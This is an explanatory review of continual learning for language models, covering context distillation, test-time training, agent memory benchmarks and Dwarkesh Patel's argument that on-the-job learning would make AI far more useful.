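Suppose the question is what the camera cost, and the database entry is 129900. With the note, the model gives $1,299 a probability of 0.95 and $129,900 a probability of 0.05. Without it, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90. The loss is then

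0.95 · ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.90) ≈ 1.99

If training raises the student's probability for $1,299 to 0.90, the loss falls to about 0.02.

The choice of questions also matters. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) points out that distilling from a single question provides a learning signal only from that question, so training a model to make general use of a text can't depend on one question. For the cents rule, the questions should include some about furniture. The teacher has the note in its context and doesn't divide furniture prices by 100, so training the student to match its answers discourages the student from dividing every price.

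According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), Askell and colleagues used the technique in 2021 to train a model to behave as if fourteen example conversations were in its context, so that it would be polite, helpful and accurate without them. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extended the technique to task instructions and found that new instructions could overwrite old ones. On a test of turning questions into database queries, distilling worked examples did 9 per cent better than training on them directly. Repeated distillation could also teach the model more examples than would fit in its context at once.

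A model can store what it learns in an adapter instead of its main weights. *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025) trains an adapter to hold the knowledge in a document by matching a teacher model's internal representations as well as its answers.

Earlier versions of context distillation usually trained the student on the teacher's answers. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes the answers itself, without seeing the context, and training moves its probabilities on those answers towards the teacher's. The loss reverses the order of the two distributions, giving KL(p_θ(·|x) ‖ p(·|x,c)). Training a model on its own answers often reduces forgetting, as the experiments with reinforcement learning found.

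*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loss but gives the teacher a different text for each question, an expert's answer to it. In the shop, this might be a correct database query written by the analyst. The teacher reads the expert's answer and then gives its own, while the student gets only the question. The model can therefore learn from its own attempts without a program that scores them.

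On a test of using software tools, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42 per cent of the problems alone and all of them with an expert's answer in its context, so the model with the answer was a good teacher for the model without it. The researchers then trained one model on tool use, science and medicine in turn. With self-distillation it kept each skill while learning the next, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost the earlier ones.

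They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. It answered 89 per cent of questions entirely correctly after self-distillation and 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98 and 80 per cent.

Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns from its context. With 3 billion weights, the teacher made poor use of the expert answers, and self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It did 4 points better than fine-tuning with 7 billion weights and 7 points better with 14 billion. It also takes about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning, and student models sometimes begin an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. A bigger obstacle to learning on the job is that somebody has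 to supply the expert answers. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

### Weights that change as the model reads

Distillation usually takes place between sessions, but test-time training changes a model's weights while it reads. In Tandon and colleagues' method, attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens. The model predicts each token as it reads, and after every 1,000 tokens it takes one gradient descent step on some of its weights to improve those predictions. If the analyst mentioned cents 50,000 tokens ago, that remark is outside the attention window and can influence the answer mainly through these weight changes.

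Updating an ordinary model like this helps only slightly, because its training didn't prepare it for the updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulate these updates during training. The model reads each training text and updates itself as it would in use, and the researchers adjust its starting weights to reduce the errors it makes as it reads. Only the last quarter of the network's blocks change during reading, and each has an extra fixed layer to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

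A model with 3 billion weights benefited from longer contexts as much as one with full attention, and it was 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. But it is meant to keep the important information and discard many details, so it might retain that this shop's prices need care but not which ones are in cents.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the model learns is lost when the context is gone. They describe an ordinary language model as learning at only two speeds. Attention adapts to every new token, while the layers that store knowledge from pretraining never change after training.

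A design from Google adds layers that update at intermediate speeds. One layer might update every 500 tokens and another every 8,000. If the faster layer overwrites something, the slower one may still have it, and training can pass it back. In one test, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. Ordinary in-context learning got much worse when the languages came one after the other. With three additional levels of memory, the model did almost as well as ordinary in-context learning did on each language separately.

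Two languages make a short sequence. Also, in one version of the design, the faster layers reset at the end of each context, so a lesson would still have to reach a slower layer to last. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) say the approach is meant to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting, but the paper itself says that forgetting is not solved in general.

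### Eight methods on the same model

In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight update methods, mostly on the same Qwen model with 8 billion weights. Two methods, ACE and GEPA, edit text. GEPA rewrites a prompt after analysing the model's failures. Four train all the weights: supervised fine-tuning, a version of self-distillation, the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and SDPO, which trains the model to favour its better answers over its worse ones. The last two compress information. Cartridges distils documents into a small trained memory that the model reads before each question, and In-place TTT adjusts some of the weights for each input and then resets them.

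The first test was a sequence of three unrelated tasks: tool use, finance and biology. GEPA adapted fast, raising its finance score by almost 40 per cent, but it lost nearly all of this gain when it moved on to biology. It had not changed any weights, only overwritten its own prompt. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore happen in text too, although a separate file for each task would probably have prevented it here. ACE was slightly steadier than GEPA. Self-distillation accumulated skill most steadily and was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three tasks. The two compression methods learned little.

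The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and facts that didn't. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA ended with the best score on changed facts, 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation did badly on both, and its score on the unchanged ones fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that train weights, as the model learned some of the changes and largely kept the rest of its knowledge.

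Part of this came from the data, because many of the Wikipedia edits changed only the formatting. When the researchers repeated the test with real changes and gave partial credit for nearly right answers, self-distillation no longer damaged the unchanged facts, but neither it nor supervised fine-tuning learned the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 on the last batch, compared with 0.17 for SDPO's starting model before training. So the failure to replace outdated facts is better established than the damage to other facts.

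The reason may be that this version of self-distillation used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulls the student back towards the old answers it is supposed to replace. That is useful for keeping a skill but not for correcting a fact. Shenfeld and colleagues got much better results with their disaster articles, but those facts were new to the model and didn't contradict anything it had already learned. If the shop changed its prices from cents to dollars, the model would have to replace a fact it had already learned, which is harder.

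In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether their share prices would rise over the next 30 days. Self-distillation's accuracy on later years reached about 62 per cent, while GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on later years as training went on. The test is weak evidence for ranking the methods, because each year had only 50 test reports and, near the end of the sequence, only one later year was left to predict. Coin flips would get at least 62 per cent of 50 predictions right about 6 per cent of the time.

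The last test used chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success from zero to 40 per cent. Both models' success rates were close to zero on ten-step chains. There was no separate set of test chains for the playbook, so some of its gain may come from earlier exposure to the same tasks.

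The study concludes that editing prompts is not enough in most of these settings. This may be true of a single prompt or playbook that the model reads in full every time, but the study did not test a library of skill files or a searchable collection of notes. Also, a small model that answers without extended reasoning is probably not very good at writing or using notes.

### Whether better notes will be enough

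People who expect notes and longer contexts to be enough argue that most of what an agent needs to learn on the job is specific to the workplace, like the cents rule, and that someone can write it down in a sentence or a document. An agent that reserves 300,000 tokens of context for permanent notes and adds 1,000 tokens a day would take 300 days to fill that space, and longer if it condenses old notes or moves the details into files. By then the developer will have released a better model, which can use the same notes and reason better in general. On this view, notes have worked poorly so far mainly because models are bad at judging what will be useful in later sessions, and developers can train them to judge this better.

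The other side thinks deep expertise isn't a collection of notes. Someone with a Hungarian dictionary and grammar can work out what a sentence means but can't follow a quick conversation, which requires using hundreds of words and rules at once. An experienced analyst may see that a sales figure is wrong before knowing why, so they couldn't have known which facts to look up. A model that learns from its context may also be limited to recombining concepts it already has, while training can give it new ones.

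Those who think notes are enough can reply that a new model already has a great deal of expertise in its weights. To do a company's accounts, it doesn't need to learn accounting from notes, only how that company does things. The disagreement is therefore partly about which jobs the model will do. Notes look sufficient for ordinary accounting, but less so for spending years developing a new branch of mathematics, where the ideas it needs may not exist when its training ends.

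*What are the real problems of continual learning?* leaves open whether it is enough to combine writing notes, retrieving them and later distilling them into the weights. If so, the main obstacles are practical, such as the cost of updating a model often or differently for each user. But a model can't fit unlimited notes into its context or distil every context it has seen. Something more basic may have to change, because brains have no hard boundary between short-term and long-term learning like the one between a model's context and its weights.

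The results so far don't settle whether facts are better kept in weights or in context. In the experiment with disaster articles, a model trained on the facts scored 89 per cent, and a model without that training scored 91 per cent with the right article in its context. This suggests that weights can hold such facts almost as well as text. However, software supplied the right article every time, so the model using it never had to work out what to look for.

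A better test would give two copies of a strong model the same year of records from one job. One copy would keep notes and the other would train its weights on the records, using the same total amount of computation. Researchers would then test both copies on new problems that require one, five or fifty lessons at once. If notes are enough, the copy with notes should keep up with the other as the number of lessons rises.

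If the copy falls behind, the researchers could have a human expert pick out the relevant notes for each problem. If that closes the gap, the problem was finding the notes, and better search might fix it. If the copy still does worse with every relevant note in its context, some of the expertise probably has to be in the weights, at least for that model. Repeating the test with a newer model would show whether the gap is shrinking.

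## How much current agents learn from experience

Several benchmarks published between June and November 2026 test whether an agent does a task better because of the tasks it did before. This is simpler to test than how notes and weights compare over a year, which would be expensive.

### Measuring what an agent has learned

A strong model can score well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. If an agent answers 80 out of 100 questions about a company's database, it may have learned the database's quirks from the early questions, or it may just be good at exploring databases. Checking whether its scores rise over time doesn't settle this, because later tasks may be easier or harder than earlier ones. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) found that agents with no memory did worse when a type of puzzle came back than when they first met it. An agent with some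 memory could therefore learn from earlier puzzles without its scores rising.

The usual way to measure how much an agent learns from experience is to run it twice on the same tasks. In the persistent run, the agent keeps what it has learned between tasks, while in the reset run it starts afresh on each task.

learning gain = persistent score − reset score

Whatever makes a task easy or hard for that agent affects both scores, so it cancels out. But an agent that already scores 95 out of 100 can't gain more than 5 points, so researchers often divide the gain by the room for improvement:

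normalised gain = (persistent score − reset score) / (maximum score − reset score)

Suppose an agent scores 40 out of 100 in the reset run and 55 in the persistent run. Its learning gain is 15 points out of a possible 60, so its normalised gain is 25 per cent. A stronger agent that goes from 80 to 85 also has a normalised gain of 25 per cent, although it gained only 5 points.

An agent can also get a high gain by doing badly in the reset run. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems on estimating patients' survival. The system with the largest gain had the worst final score, and its gain was large because it did even worse without its notes. An evaluation therefore needs both the gain, which measures how much an agent learned, and the final score, which measures how well it did the work.

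### A quarter of the possible gain

The tasks in Continual Learning Bench have hidden structure that a model can't know from its original training. One uses a database that mixes cents and dollars, as the online shop's does. The agent answers 40 questions and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Its score for a correct answer is the share of those 15 queries it didn't use, so an agent that remembers how the database works can score much higher on later questions. After question 20 the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

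The other five tasks are fixing bugs in two software projects, working out which radio channels are occupied, forecasting a furniture retailer's sales, playing poker against opponents with fixed habits, and estimating survival from a fictional disease using five differently biased studies. Two or three experts in each field checked that the task was realistic and that early lessons would help later.

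The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its work in its context and no other memory, had an average normalised gain of 25.4 per cent. The table shows the normalised gains for the three models that Asawa and colleagues tested both with the full history and with notes the models wrote themselves.

| Model | Full history (%) | Own notes (%) | Other memory systems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
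| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | Mem0 20.2, ACE 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | not tested |

Keeping the full history usually worked better than a dedicated memory system. But Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, learned as much as GPT-5.4 did with its full history, and Gemini did slightly better with notes than with its full history. ACE, the playbook method, gained less than half as much as the full history and cost more than three times as much to run. The comparison also favored the full history because each series had only 12 to 120 tasks, whereas a year of work would not fit in the context.

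These averages combine very different results. In the radio task, some transmitters go silent for long periods, and an agent that looks only at the latest scan will miss them. With its full history, GPT-5.4 raised its average accuracy from 0.22 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 did much worse with notes. It won 115 big blinds (the larger of the game's two compulsory bets) over 120 hands, compared with about 317 in the reset run. The researchers ran each reset agent only once per task, so luck may account for part of the difference.

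Asawa and colleagues report that agents often cling to early false beliefs even when feedback shows that their answers are wrong. Their examples also show agents overreacting to feedback and failing to use relevant information. In the sales task, an agent with a score of 0.945 decided that it had overestimated demand in New York and forecast flat sales of about 228 bed frames a year. Its next score was 0.936, and it gave this one result far too much weight, switching to a forecast of 16 per cent annual growth, reaching 580 a year. In the survival task, an agent could have used information from earlier studies for 28 groups of patients, but it decided that those groups didn't apply to the current study and gave the same estimate for all of them.

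### Adding written skills to retained context

An agent can turn its experience into skill files instead of relying on a record of what happened. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps, using 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks ran roughly from easy to hard so that later ones could use skills from earlier ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise its skills.

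The persistent runs did better than the reset runs in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, counting only tasks where both runs produced a valid answer. To find out how much the skills contributed, the researchers also tested two models in three fields with agents that kept their history and feedback but couldn't write skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.469 for the reset runs, 0.585 with history but no skills, and 0.582 with both. The normalised gains were about 22 and 21 per cent, so the skills added nothing on average. The experiment doesn't show how well skills would work alone, because the agents that wrote skills also kept their history. Skills might help more once the history no longer fits in the context.

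When an answer had to match the reference exactly, agents with skills did better in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. On open-ended tasks, which a language model graded against a list of criteria, agents with only their history did better in five of six. A written procedure is useful when the output must have a fixed form, but it may lead an agent to repeat an old approach when the task needs a new one.

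Some of the gains may also come from learning how the test marks answers. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on exact answers rose from 0.321 to 0.857, whether or not it wrote skills. It may have learned more about the expected answer format than about medicine. That is still useful, since employers have preferred formats too, but it probably wouldn't help much in another hospital.

The weakest model, GPT-4o, built a larger skill library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. It tended to save a narrow skill for each task instead of combining related lessons, so library size is a poor measure of learning.

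### Faster starts on research problems

Experience might save an agent time even if it doesn't improve the final result. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind noisy data. The agents had 30 minutes for each problem and could submit many solutions, but had to choose one at the end without seeing any scores on the hidden test data. A persistent agent kept its conversation, files and code between problems, while a reset agent began each problem with an empty workspace.

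The table shows how far the persistent agent's best solution so far was ahead of the reset agent's, in points out of 100. A negative number means the reset agent was ahead.

| Agent's model | After 25% of the time | After 50% | After 75% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.7 | 21.3 | 24.6 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.6 | 26.1 | 13.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9 | 1.6 | −6.2 | −0.5 |
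| GPT-5.6-Sol | 11.4 | 9.5 | 3.5 | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.3 | 19.8 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| Average | 24.0 | 15.7 | 6.5 | 1.2 |

Much of the early lead came from submitting a valid solution sooner, since an agent scored zero until it had one. Kimi K3 took an average of 9.5 minutes to produce its first valid solution in the persistent run and 18.7 minutes in the reset run. When the researchers started the clock at each agent's first valid solution, only Sonnet 4.6 kept a clear lead. When they also subtracted the quality of that first solution, every persistent agent fell behind. Experience helped the agents find a first solution sooner, and helped some find a better one, but it didn't make them better at improving a solution.

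Sonnet 4.6 was also the only agent whose chosen solutions were clearly better in the persistent run, by 7.6 points on average. Most of this gain came from two of the nine groups of problems, and its average gain across the other seven was 1.2 points. The other four agents' gains were between −0.9 and 0.4 points.

Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs, so the results for individual agents are uncertain. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times with GPT-5.6-Sol, its average lead over the 30 minutes varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the 6.1-point lead they had reported. The early advantage is better established, because all five agents were ahead a quarter of the way through and at the halfway point.

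A reset agent can catch up on these problems because it can rediscover what it needs from the data. Some of what people learn at work can't be rediscovered this way. For example, if a client once said that they hate pie charts, an agent without that memory can't learn it by spending more time on the spreadsheet. The finding of small final gains therefore applies best to technical problems that an agent can solve from scratch in the time it has.

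### Returning puzzles and unseen ones

An agent that improves at a task may have memorised how to do that task, or it may have become better at similar tasks. Continual-ARC measures the two separately, using puzzles from the ARC-AGI tests. In these puzzles, a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another, for example by moving objects or filling cells, and the solver must infer the rule from examples.

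Lenton and colleagues gave agents 25 puzzles, each of which appeared eight times with other puzzles in between. The grid was new every time, so an agent could reuse a rule but not an old answer. An agent received a 1-point penalty for each example it requested and each wrong answer. If it failed to solve a puzzle, its penalty was the full budget of 16 points. After these 200 rounds, the researchers froze the agent and tested it on new grids for the same 25 puzzles to measure memorising, and on 100 unseen puzzles to measure generalising.

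They then calculated the persistent run's saving as a share of the budget the reset run used. If the reset run uses 60 per cent of its budget and the persistent run uses 45 per cent, the saving is 15/60 = 25 per cent. This is the same calculation as normalised gain, with budget use in place of scores. The table gives the results for two open models. The figures for GLM's own notes combine three runs.

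| Model | What it kept | Saved on returning puzzles (%) | Saved on unseen puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Its own notes | −1 | −1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Examples it had paid for | 37 | −1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | A program for each puzzle | 65 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Weights trained by a stronger model | 57 | 29 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Its own notes | 25 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Examples it had paid for | 44 | −2 |
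| GLM-5.3 Flash | A program for each puzzle | 81 | 5 |

With both models, storing the examples saved more on returning puzzles than letting the agent write its own notes. Storing a program for each puzzle saved the most, but the researchers' software told the model to write the programs, checked them against the examples and ran them when a puzzle returned. Neither method measurably helped with unseen puzzles, since a program written for one rule doesn't solve a puzzle with a different rule. Different puzzles share many basic operations, so an agent might have done better by storing those operations for reuse, but none of the agents stored them.

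Training the weights saved 29 per cent on unseen puzzles, but the training relied on a stronger model, GLM. Qwen played the puzzles, and GLM, which was also given a page of advice on how to play, produced the move it would have made in each situation Qwen reached. The researchers then trained an adapter so that Qwen would imitate those moves. They also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation without GLM, but neither worked. The result therefore shows that a model's weights can absorb general lessons from a better model during a short series of tasks, but not that a model can learn those lessons by itself. The strongest models would have to learn that way because they have no better model to imitate.

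The teacher's help doesn't fully explain the advantage of weights over notes. In another experiment, GLM played the whole series, solved 98 per cent of the puzzles and wrote notes and programs for Qwen. When both models also had expert guidance, Qwen saved 34 per cent on returning puzzles but nothing measurable on unseen ones.

Training Qwen's weights partly taught it to operate the agent software. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles with that software and 31 in a simpler setup. After training, it solved between 47 and 52, so it had also become better at the puzzles themselves. Training on 50 puzzles from two users raised the saving on unseen puzzles to 40 per cent. Training on four users' puzzles gave 39 per cent, so variety beyond two users does not seem to have helped further.

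### Feedback and second attempts

The *Continual Learning Exam* uses more realistic work, but its main results don't measure learning gain. It has 120 series of five professional assignments each. In one series, an engineer's agent first lists the bug fixes that affect a company's computer chip, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, adapt the fixes, check the chip's security and write corrections for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and those it doesn't reach count as failures.

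The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2 per cent of the tasks with one attempt at each. In a separate run, where it received feedback after a failure and could try once more, it passed 47.7 per cent. The median improvement across 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points. But the agents kept their external stores between tasks in both runs, so this figure combines the effects of feedback and a second attempt. Even an agent that forgot everything after each task could benefit from another try. The researchers point out that measuring what agents carried over from one task to the next would require a matching run that reset the stores between tasks.

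The total of 47.7 per cent doesn't show how much the agent learned either. Suppose an agent learns nothing but has a 75 per cent chance of passing any assignment it reaches. It has a 56 per cent chance (0.75²) of passing the first two, and so on. On average it would pass 46 per cent of the five assignments, almost the same as the best system. The exam shows that long sequences of connected work are still difficult for agents, since the best system completed all five assignments in only 28 of the 120 series.

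### Keeping, retrieving and using experience

An agent benefits from a lesson only if it keeps the lesson, retrieves it at the right time and uses it well. Records of individual runs sometimes show which of these steps failed, but the learning gain alone doesn't.

Some agents don't save the information they need for later tasks. Lenton and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna in three harnesses (software that runs a model as an agent). In prime-agent, a note lasted beyond the current session only if the agent saved it as "global". The instructions explained this, but the agent never saved a note that way. Another harness, hermes-agent, saved skills and loaded them every time a puzzle came back, but the skills contained general advice that didn't reduce the agent's costs.

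Retrieval can fail even when the agent has saved the right information. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every puzzle in prime-agent, but the software showed it only six entries at a time and selected them before it had information about which puzzle was next. As a result, the model received the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle returned.

The agent in the survival task, by contrast, had already seen information from earlier studies that it could have applied to the 28 groups, but it dismissed those groups as irrelevant. Better search would not have helped unless it also changed that judgement.

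Qin and colleagues tested the use of experience more directly by putting lessons in the agent's context. Agents working on a series of energy-forecasting problems received summaries of earlier experiments from the same series, summaries from an unrelated series, or none. Compared with unrelated summaries, relevant ones improved the first solutions of Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but all three then made slower progress overall, and their final results changed little or got worse. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated summaries improved the final results about as much as relevant ones did. The test covered only one series of problems, but it suggests that an agent can have a relevant lesson in its context and gain little from it. One possible reason is that a lesson can be too specific. In one case, a detailed summary led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of model.

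It matters which step fails, because the success rates of the steps multiply. Suppose an agent keeps 90 per cent of the lessons it needs, retrieves 26 per cent of those when they are relevant (about GLM's rate) and uses 80 per cent of the ones it retrieves. It benefits from 0.90 × 0.26 × 0.80 = 19 per cent of its lessons. Keeping every lesson would raise this only to 21 per cent, but raising retrieval to 90 per cent would raise it to 65 per cent.

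Simple instructions can help with all three steps. When the researchers told GPT-6 Luna to store anything that might help later, its savings on returning puzzles rose from nothing measurable to 42 per cent in prime-agent, though the other two harnesses showed no clear improvement. With detailed guidance to write a program for each puzzle, test it, store it and reuse it, the savings were between 62 and 72 per cent in all three harnesses. So the model could store and reuse knowledge well, but it didn't work out what to store by itself. The people who wrote the guidance already knew which kind of memory would work for these puzzles, while an agent in a new job would often have to find that out.

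### Results from newer models

The 25 per cent figure from Continual Learning Bench is for a model released in February 2026, and later models are considerably more capable. But the studies that include newer models don't show learning gains rising with general ability. In the research problems, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 80.5 points in its reset runs, compared with 72.9 for GPT-5.4, yet its final solutions were slightly worse with experience than without it. The same was true of Opus 5. Strong models have less room to improve, but that can't explain a loss. Losses of less than one point may be due to chance, however.

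GPT-6 Luna, the newest model in these studies, also saved nothing measurable on returning puzzles when it had only the harnesses' standard instructions. With expert guidance, it saved 62 to 72 per cent. This gap is a useful measure for later models because it should shrink if they become better at judging for themselves what is worth remembering.

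## The argument that learning on the job would make AI more useful

An agent that learns little from experience can still be very useful, so how much value better learning would add is a separate question. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, made the best-known case that it would add a great deal. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more building small language-model tools for podcast production jobs like cleaning up transcripts and finding clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, which impressed him, but unlike his human editors, they didn't get better with practice.

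Patel argues that much valuable work depends on local knowledge that isn't in any training data. People acquire this knowledge through practice and correction. Current AI systems retain too little of it, and prompts, notes and periodic retraining don't make up the difference. A system that learned on the job as people do would therefore be worth much more. Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

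### How much of a job is local

In a follow-up, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist whose work includes looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher at the dinner replied that this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that they would have to train it for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, then start again for the next laboratory and the next small task. Factory workers have similar knowledge. MiMfg Magazine's *When Experience Walks Out the Door* (2026) describes technicians who can diagnose a machine by its sound and take this ability with them when they retire.

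One objection is that developers can train most skills into a model once, for all customers. AI companies already pay professionals to write practice tasks, and it is cheaper to teach one model to use a spreadsheet than to have every customer's copy learn separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers. But he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is particular to one company, and how much it varies from day to day even for the same person. The two sides disagree about how much of a job can be taught in advance, which probably differs a lot between jobs such as tax accountant and wedding planner.

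Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a lack of learning usually wasn't what held models back. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Greenblatt noted that models working alone on software couldn't match a person given three hours, typically because they were bad at acting as agents or got confused. That was a reasonable description of models in mid-2025, but the objection weakens as models improve. Suppose a model fails 60 out of 100 tasks, 10 of them because it lacks local knowledge. If its successor avoids 45 of the other 50 failures, the share caused by missing local knowledge rises from a sixth to two-thirds.

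### What it costs to train a person

Patel's comparison with human editors leaves out what it took to train them. Mowshowitz points out that for years many employees cost their employers more than they bring in, and that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency. He also accepts an estimate by the model Claude Opus that people spend one hour learning for every two hours they work, and that a little less than half of this learning happens on the job. A company that invested this much in a single AI "employee" might get something far better than Patel's tools.

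Most of that investment pays for general education, however, and a language model already has much of that when a customer first uses it. Patel values how little preparation the local part of human workers' training needs. His editors noticed what the audience responded to and what excited him, and adjusted. Nobody had to build a training environment for each part of their job. By Mowshowitz's own figures, the local part still takes almost half an hour for every two hours of work, but it happens during the working day.

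### Teaching by written instructions

Patel compares current methods to a way of teaching the saxophone in which each student tries once and is sent away at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and attempts a Charlie Parker piece without having practised. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel had a similar experience when he wrote essays with a model. It began to make good suggestions after he had rewritten its first few paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Claude Code, a coding agent, sometimes undid an improvement that it and Patel had worked out together, because the summary of its context left out the reason for the change.

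Mowshowitz thinks the comparison understates what a teacher can do with a model. The instructions can run to a million tokens, the student can look up far more and use programs, and the teacher can send in the same student in the same mental state as often as necessary. Mowshowitz is confident that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. The other problems have simpler solutions. Patel could save some of his rewritten paragraphs and show them to the model at the start of each session, and Claude Code could explain an improvement in a code comment, as programmers do for their colleagues.

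Patel's own podcast seems to have adopted something like this. According to a sponsor's message published with Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), his team uses an agent that consults a file of his preferences to suggest edits and pick clips. An advertisement is weak evidence that the agent does this well, and the podcast still has editors. But finding clips was one of the jobs at which Patel had rated models five out of ten, and the agent does it using a text file. His objection still applies to preferences that nobody can write down. An editor, for example, may feel that a cut is wrong without being able to give a rule for it. Patel expects summaries of such tacit skill to work badly outside software, because less of the work in other fields is already text.

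Retraining doesn't require anyone to state a rule. Greenblatt argues that reinforcement learning could resemble how people learn at work, mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do, and they learn less from each example. But Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and thinks that simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems if a company offered it in an easy form. Patel doubts that a model could build good practice exercises for itself from a few general comments, and thinks that building them by hand for every small task isn't worthwhile. A customer who trains a model also has to repeat the work when a better one comes out, or stay with the old one. These objections show that retraining is inconvenient for a small business, but not that it can't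 close the gap.

Businesses may not need models that fit into human jobs, because they can reorganize work around what models do well. Mowshowitz expects them to do this, and thinks even models stuck at the level of mid-2025 would have a transformative effect as a result. Patel answers that a model with human abilities would spread without such reorganization. It could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and an employer who had tested one copy could take on another without the usual risk of a bad hire. He infers from slow adoption outside coding that models still lack some human abilities. The inference is plausible, but it doesn't show which abilities are missing, since employers would also hesitate to use a model that learned quickly but made a serious mistake once a week.

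### Learning once and using it many times

Even costly learning can be worthwhile if the system uses the result often enough. Suppose teaching an agent the peculiarities of a company's invoices costs $300 and then saves 6 cents per invoice. The company recovers its money after 5,000 invoices. That takes about two weeks at 10,000 invoices a month, but more than two years at 200 a month, by which time the invoices or the model will probably have changed.

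*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) has a fuller formula for comparing an agent whose developers only maintain its software with one whose model they also train:

total cost = F + Σ (Mₜ + Gₜ + Oₜ + Nₜ · cₜ + Eₜ), for t from 1 to T

F is the cost of setting up the system. In each period t, M is the labour of maintaining and reviewing it, G is the computation for training, O is the fixed running cost, N is the number of tasks, c is the cost of serving each one, and E is the cost of failures not counted elsewhere. Training is meant to reduce c and E, but it adds to G and may add to M because people have to check the new version. Whether training pays depends on how often the work recurs, whether the failures follow patterns the model can learn, and whether training introduces new faults.

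The cost of writing lessons down can also be spread over many cases. *ESCROW* (2026), a study of agents that carry out company procedures, treats building a skill library as a one-time cost. But the agent has to read the relevant skills each time, which adds to the cost of each case. In *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), a run of 398 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $89 without past experience, $456 with all of it in the context, and $126 with a method that matches tasks to stored experience. Past experience therefore added about 92 cents per task when all of it was in the context and 9 cents with the matching method. A lesson in the model's weights takes up no context, which favours training for lessons that nearly every task needs.

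Copies of an AI model could also pool what they learn, whereas a human editor's experience stays mostly with that editor. The result, in Patel's words, would be that "one AI is basically learning how to do every single job in the world". He thinks such a system might become superintelligent quite rapidly without further improvements to its algorithms. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested to him that specialized agents might learn on the job and send what they learned to a central model, which would absorb it in batches.

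The benefit of adding copies falls as their experiences overlap. Suppose a job has 10,000 equally common lessons and each agent encounters one at random every day. In a year, one agent would learn about 358 different lessons, while a pool of 100 agents would learn about 9,740, or 27 times as many. A thousand more agents could add only the remaining 260. In real jobs, some lessons are much rarer than others, so adding agents keeps helping at larger pool sizes, mainly with unusual cases.

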